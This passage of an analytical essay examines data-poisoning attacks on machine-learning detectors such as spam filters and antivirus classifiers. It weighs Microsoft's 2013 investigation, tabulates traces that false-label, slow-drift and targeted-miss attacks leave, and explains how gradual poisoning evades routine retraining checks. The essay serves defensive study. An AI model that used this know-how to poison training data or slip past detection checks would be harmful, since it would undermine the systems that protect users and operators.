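If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacked, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even before counting the cost of building it. For poisoning, Raff and colleagues set *p* close to zero. They say the values come from their own judgement, so the calculation isn't evidence that poisoning is rare. It also suits poisoning badly, because poisoning can cause errors on inputs that don't come from the attacker. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, made the filter misclassify other people's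 legitimate mail.

The practical advice holds up better. Microsoft responded to the attacks of 2013 by detecting altered harmless files automatically, narrowing its signatures and proposing stricter rules for sharing samples. AVG's former technology chief said its problem stopped after the company installed special filters and improved its detection engine. Neither account mentions a learning method with mathematical guarantees. Raff and colleagues also recommend signing each piece of training data cryptographically so that nobody can change it later. But this would have done little against the attackers of Microsoft and Gmail, who sent false data through the normal channels before anyone could have signed it. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may still poison the source.

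### What a hidden attack would leave behind

The usual reply to sceptics is that a successful hidden attack leaves no record. This is least convincing for false-alarm attacks, where only the planning can stay hidden. It is more convincing for attacks that cause misses, although the attacker still has to put something into the training data.

| Attack | Trace to expect | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
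| False labels from many accounts | Groups of accounts that report the same messages | Compare the reporting histories of accounts |
| Slow poisoning over many retrainings | Small changes that keep going in one direction | Compare the detector with a version from months earlier |
| Training a detector to miss one input | Training examples that resemble the input it missed | Retrain without those examples and test again |
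| Provoked false alarms | Altered copies of the flagged file, or a cluster of complaints | Search for near-copies and shared senders |

Routine checks can overlook some of these traces. Bursztein advises operators to compare each new classifier with the previous one and to test it on a fixed set of attacks and normal content. An attacker who shifts a detector by 2% per retraining causes little change in any one comparison, but 26 such shifts compound to 67%. A detector trained to miss a single input would probably pass the fixed-set test, just as it would probably pass the Berkeley group's test on known intrusions. The traces can also disappear when a detector discards old training data, which may include the poison.

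After the attacks of 2013, Microsoft searched the previous three months for signs that somebody had used its products as a weapon without its knowledge. Batchelder and Jia report six suspicious events and "nothing conclusive". They also checked whether anybody was sending false reports that appeared to come from customers' computers. They concentrated on computers that connected through Tor, one in every 100,000, and found nothing.

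This is some evidence against a large hidden campaign, but the search was narrow. It covered only three months, and the check on customers' reports would have missed an attacker who didn't use Tor. Microsoft began the search only after a very visible failure, and a company that has never had one has less reason to search. Other antivirus companies examined their systems after hearing about Microsoft's experience, and those that found altered files had not been the first to raise the alarm publicly.

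Many companies may not know what to look for. Raff and colleagues cite two surveys, from 2021 and 2022, as showing that most practitioners were completely unfamiliar with attacks on machine learning. In a 2020 study of 28 companies in 11 industries, only six were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. Raff and colleagues use these figures to show that companies aren't equipped for the task. The same figures also weaken the argument from missing cases, because people who don't know about poisoning are unlikely to recognise it or report it.

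Even people who suspect an attack may not have access to the evidence. The Amazon representative who answered the British seller had "almost zero ability" to help with suspicious buyers because the representative could see little of the buyers' side of the marketplace. At Microsoft, Batchelder decided it didn't matter who had sent the altered files, since the whole industry needed to repair the same weakness. That was a sensible priority for a defender, but it left the attacker's identity and purpose unknown.

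The lack of publicly known cases is still some evidence that successful hidden attacks are rare. If one in 100 such attacks eventually became public, the chance that none of 300 had come to light would be only about 5%. If one in ten became public, the chance would be about the same for 28 attacks. Nobody has measured the real proportion. To estimate it, an operator could have one team secretly plant harmless poison in a working system and count how often the people who run the system find it.
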